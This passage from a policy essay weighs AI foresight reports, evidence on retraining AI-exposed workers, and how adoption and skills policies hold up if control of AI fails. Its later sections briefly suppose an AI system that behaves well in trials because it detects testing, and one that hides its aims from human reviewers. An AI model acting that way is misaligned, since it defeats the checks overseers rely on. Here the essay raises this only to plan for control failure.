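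Their three scenarios with superintelligence are more informative. If several developers each control a superintelligence, governments should cooperate to avoid war. If a single developer controls the only one, governments should cooperate to make sure it serves humanity. If nobody can control it, governments should prevent anyone from building it. Capability is equally high in all three scenarios, but the analysts recommend preventing development only where control fails. This is useful evidence about the mechanism because it shows how two analysts reason when they vary control, but it cannot show what a government would do with the same scenarios.

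The five scenarios also leave out hard-to-control systems that fall short of AGI, the kind involved in the break-ins of summer 2026. Cass-Beggs and da Mota pair low controllability only with superintelligence, because they think less capable systems are easier to control. They do mention accidents with unreliable agents in a scenario that falls short of AGI, but that scenario doesn't assume low controllability.

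Comparing five documents cannot establish whether assuming AI is controllable causes foresight to omit measures for keeping control. Two of the five leave open whether AI can be controlled, and the same two propose such measures. If the assumption and the recommendations were unrelated, this overlap would still occur by chance one time in ten. The documents were also not chosen at random, and the two that leave control open have the broadest mandates. Without a document that has a broad mandate but assumes control, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the assumption from that of the mandate. Some foresight cannot help answer the question because it makes no recommendations. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026), for example, offers four scenarios and expressly avoids specific policy guidance.

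An experiment would be more convincing. A foresight team could randomly assign half the participants in one workshop to scenarios in which control varies and the other half to scenarios in which it doesn't, then compare the policies the two groups recommend. On the evidence so far, mandate better explains the Australian and OECD lists, while the Forum's list is better explained by how it was put together.

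### Does retraining work?

Incomplete advice can still be good. The best evidence on retraining workers whose jobs AI could affect comes from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main US job training programme. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examines 108,215 periods of training between 2012 and 2023. It classes workers as exposed to AI if machine learning suited the tasks of their old occupation better than those of the median occupation. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the most common exposed jobs included customer service representative, cashier and office clerk.

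People were not assigned to training at random, so Hyman and colleagues matched each trainee with a similar person who had received only help with finding a job. Both came from the same broad occupation, had similar AI exposure, left the programme in the same year, and were as alike as possible in age, education, location and other characteristics. The researchers then compared their earnings for three quarters after the programme.

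Trainees from AI-exposed jobs earned about $1,470 more per quarter, in 2010 dollars, than their matched comparison group, a gain of roughly 14%. This was 25% smaller than the gain for trainees from less exposed jobs, which was therefore about $1,960. Trainees who aimed for occupations highly exposed to AI gained only about $1,040.

A later version of the study, with data up to 2024, found that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 per quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute this mainly to moves into occupations less exposed to AI, and partly to courses in skills that complement it. Some of these moves may not protect people for long. Customer service representatives often became truck drivers or removal workers, and the Forum calls the combination of AI with robotics a critical uncertainty for manual jobs too.

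The results have other limits. Matching cannot account for differences missing from the records, such as motivation. Occupation codes were available for only 22% of training periods, although people with and without codes looked similar. Nine months is also too short to show whether a new career lasts.

The state of the labour market matters even more for planning. In the first version of the study, most of the gains came from recent years in which employers struggled to find staff. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate helps more when companies have to consider people they would normally reject. If AI displaced millions of workers at once, employers could be choosy and retraining might bring much smaller gains. An earlier review of more than 200 evaluations suggested instead that such programmes work better when jobs are scarce, so this is not settled. Nobody has tested retraining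 in conditions like those in The Age of Displacement.

Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, are less optimistic about the same programme. They used more than 23 million records from 2017 to 2023 to examine whether participants' wages recovered and whether their new jobs involved less routine work. Wages often rose, but participants rarely moved into work that was harder to automate, and many returned to their old field. Those who received formal training had earned about half as much beforehand as those who did not, so Jacobs and Canedy warn that part of the trainees' improvement may be a recovery from an unusually bad period.

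Hyman and colleagues' matched comparison deals with that problem better, since trainees and their matches had similar earnings before the programme, so the gain in earnings is probably real. But Jacobs and Canedy's results give good reason to doubt that it protects workers against the next round of automation. They found that employer-led programmes, especially apprenticeships, were the most successful, and concluded that the US system is not well equipped to move large numbers of workers between industries.

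Training people to use AI differs from training them for another job. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide, Galiani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant, and then a further task without AI. The assistant improved everyone's performance and helped people with less education the most, but education still affected how well people worked without it. These results strongly support wide access to AI for a government that wants to reduce inequality at work. They give less support to replacing education with access, because the benefit depends partly on having the assistant.

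### The same measures when control fails

Faster adoption increases the loss if control fails, which is L in the earlier arithmetic. It gives AI systems more access, and an agent that can make payments or change patient records can do more harm. It also makes organisations more dependent on these systems. Once the staff who used to do the work have left or forgotten how, shutting down an AI system becomes expensive, so managers have a reason to keep it running despite signs of trouble.

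Suppose a company earns an extra £1 million a year by handing a process to AI agents. If it has to shut them down because they misbehave, it loses £20 million while it rebuilds the process. For £300,000 a year it could keep enough trained staff to take over, which would cut that loss to £2 million. The table shows what the company can expect to gain each year.

| Yearly chance of a shutdown | Gain without trained staff | Gain with trained staff |
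|---|---|---|
| 0% (control assumed) | £1m | £0.7m |
| 1% | £0.8m | £0.68m |
| 5% | £0 | £0.6m |
| 10% | £1m loss | £0.5m |

The staff are worth their cost if the chance is above about 1.7%. A company certain of control will dismiss them and save £300,000 a year. At 5%, dismissing them cancels the whole benefit of adoption, whereas a company with trained staff still gains substantially. Adoption and preparation for failure can therefore support each other, and a subsidy for AI agents could require a plan for running without them. Some companies would keep a fallback even if they never doubted their agents, because networks and suppliers fail too. In The Age of Displacement, outages and restrictions on computing power destabilise whole economies.

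Another argument for adoption is that it serves as preparation. People who use AI in minor tasks can discover its faults before they rely on it for important ones, and customers who demand reliability give developers a reason to provide it. Organisations that avoid AI may be unable to defend themselves against attackers who use it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list both slow and excessive adoption among the national security risks. They conclude that a country may be unable to keep to a sensible level on its own, because others could gain an advantage by adopting more.

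The Forum's advice to start with small, low-risk experiments works well in most of these cases because it limits access and gives people time to learn while mistakes do little harm. It is less helpful when a system behaves well in a trial because it has detected that it is being tested, and "build fast" leaves little time to discover this. Such experiments also don't cover informal use. Jobs and Skills Australia found that many employees already use AI tools on their own initiative, often without their employer's oversight.

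Oversight skills are probably the most useful part of the skills agenda if control fails. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), which describes a randomised trial of a short training programme, treats checking AI output for accuracy, bias and relevance as part of AI competence. Courses that teach this could help people notice errors, but they would do little against a system that hides its aims well and would not help a reviewer who has three seconds per decision.

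Familiarity with AI may matter less than knowledge of the work itself. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, skilled programmers caught far more hidden defects than beginners, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If that holds in other fields, a nurse checking an AI system's advice needs clinical training more than a course on writing prompts. Consistent with this, Jobs and Skills Australia expects formal qualifications to remain valuable for expertise and critical thinking. The Forum's plan for younger staff to teach older ones about AI would then provide only part of the training needed, since older staff often know better what a correct answer looks like.

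Retraining people for other occupations protects their incomes, which is good whether or not control fails, but it also disperses the people who could run a process by hand. A bank that retrains all its payment clerks as care workers has no one to process payments if it must switch off its agents. It could pay some former clerks to practise the work a few days a year, as armies pay reservists.

Automation may also make it harder to train new experts, because junior employees traditionally learn a job by doing its routine parts, which are the parts companies automate first. Jobs and Skills Australia has found no widespread loss of entry-level jobs so far, and expects such jobs to involve more judgement and more checking of AI output. But beginners who have never done the work will find it hard to check. Apprenticeships could help, because they let people practise under an experienced colleague.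 They also did best in Jacobs and Canedy's data, so a government could justify them on earnings alone, even if it expects never to need the extra people who can do the work without AI.
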